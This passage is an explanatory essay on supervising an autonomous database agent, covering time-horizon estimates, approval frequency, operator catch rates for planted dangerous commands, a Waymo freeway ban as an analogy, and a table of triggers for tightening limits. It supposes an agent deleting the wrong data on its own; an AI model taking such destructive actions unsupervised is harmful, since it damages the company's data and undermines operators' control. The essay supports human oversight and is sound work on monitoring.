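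Tests suggest that agents could handle longer tasks than people usually give them. In the same study, Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, a length researchers call the model's time horizon. Newer models can probably handle longer tasks.

An agent with a five-hour time horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. As Anthropic points out, the figure measures a task's difficulty for a person, not how long the model runs, and comes from tests in which mistakes have no real consequences. A company therefore can't conclude from it that the agent is safe to leave alone for five hours.

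An agent can handle only much shorter tasks when it has to be more reliable. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent is equally likely to fail at any point in a task, so that its chance of success halves for every five hours the task would take a person. It would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 46 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about four minutes. To fail only once in 10,000 attempts, it would be limited to tasks that take a person less than three seconds. Real failures don't follow such a neat pattern, and most do no lasting damage. But an agent with a long time horizon can still fail far too often to be trusted with unsupervised deletions.

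Time horizons are more useful for deciding how much reversible work to delegate. A company could let an agent spend a night rebuilding software on a separate copy and test the result in the morning, because a failed attempt would do little harm. The database agent can also take its 990 harmless actions without asking an operator. It needs to stop about every two and a half hours on average because it takes ten high-risk actions a day. A longer time horizon alone wouldn't be a reason to change how often it stops.

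Longer stretches between stops also leave more to check at the end. If an operator looked at the database agent's work only once a day, they would have 1,000 actions to review and would need tests and summaries from other software to do it properly.

Anthropic advises governments against requiring human approval for every action, and suggests asking instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. This advice makes sense for work that people can test and correct. But when a deletion takes nine seconds, people still have to intervene before the command runs to be effective.

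### When to return to tighter limits

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

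Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that safety problems halted Waymo's freeway rides in California for the second time in 2026. The company had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but the problem came back. The restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

In its February letter, Waymo reported 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. But an average over all those miles can hide a serious weakness in one rare situation. Asking for help may not prevent such failures, because a car that doesn't recognise a construction closure won't ask about it.

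The new limits were fairly narrow. Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets, and the company said it would continue freeway tests with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The database company could also restrict one type of action without shutting down the whole agent. If the agent emptied the wrong scratch area, for example, the company could revoke its permission to move or delete tables but let it keep rebuilding indexes.

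The company should choose its triggers before anything goes wrong, when nobody is under pressure to explain away a bad result. The following would suit the database agent:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| An action that the agent took alone destroys data, or would have done so without a backup | Require approval for that type of action and start its record again |
| The agent gets a new model, tool or permission | Require approval for every type of action that the change could affect |
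| The company merges with another or reorganises its data | Require approval for changes to the affected tables |
| The operator refuses ten or more requests in a week | Pause deletions until someone finds the cause |
| The operator approves two planted dangerous commands in a row | Pause high-risk actions until a second reviewer is available |
| Requests wait longer than the agreed limit | Allow only reversible steps |

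In the earlier examples, the operator refuses about 67 of every 1,000 requests, or four to five a week, so ten refusals in a week would happen by chance only about once a year. An operator with a 90% catch rate would approve two planted commands in a row only 1% of the time. One with the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment would do so about 75% of the time.

Software can apply most of these responses automatically, much as Claude Code goes back to asking a person after repeated blocks. A person should decide when to loosen the limits again, based on new evidence about the situation that caused the failure. For example, if Waymo's cars handled 300 construction closures correctly after a fix, the company could be reasonably confident that they fail in fewer than 1% of such closures. Another million miles of ordinary driving would not support that conclusion.

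An agent using Plaut and colleagues' method would ask more often again in unfamiliar situations. But it might miss some changes, so a merger should trigger tighter limits even if the agent reports no uncertainty.

Tighter limits also have to be workable. If the company responded to a loss by requiring approval for everything, it would only overload the operator. Removing the agent's permission to delete anything would be safer and take little of the operator's time. The company should also keep sending its operators some routine deletions to review in quiet periods, because people who haven't reviewed one for a year may not judge one well when the agent needs their approval.
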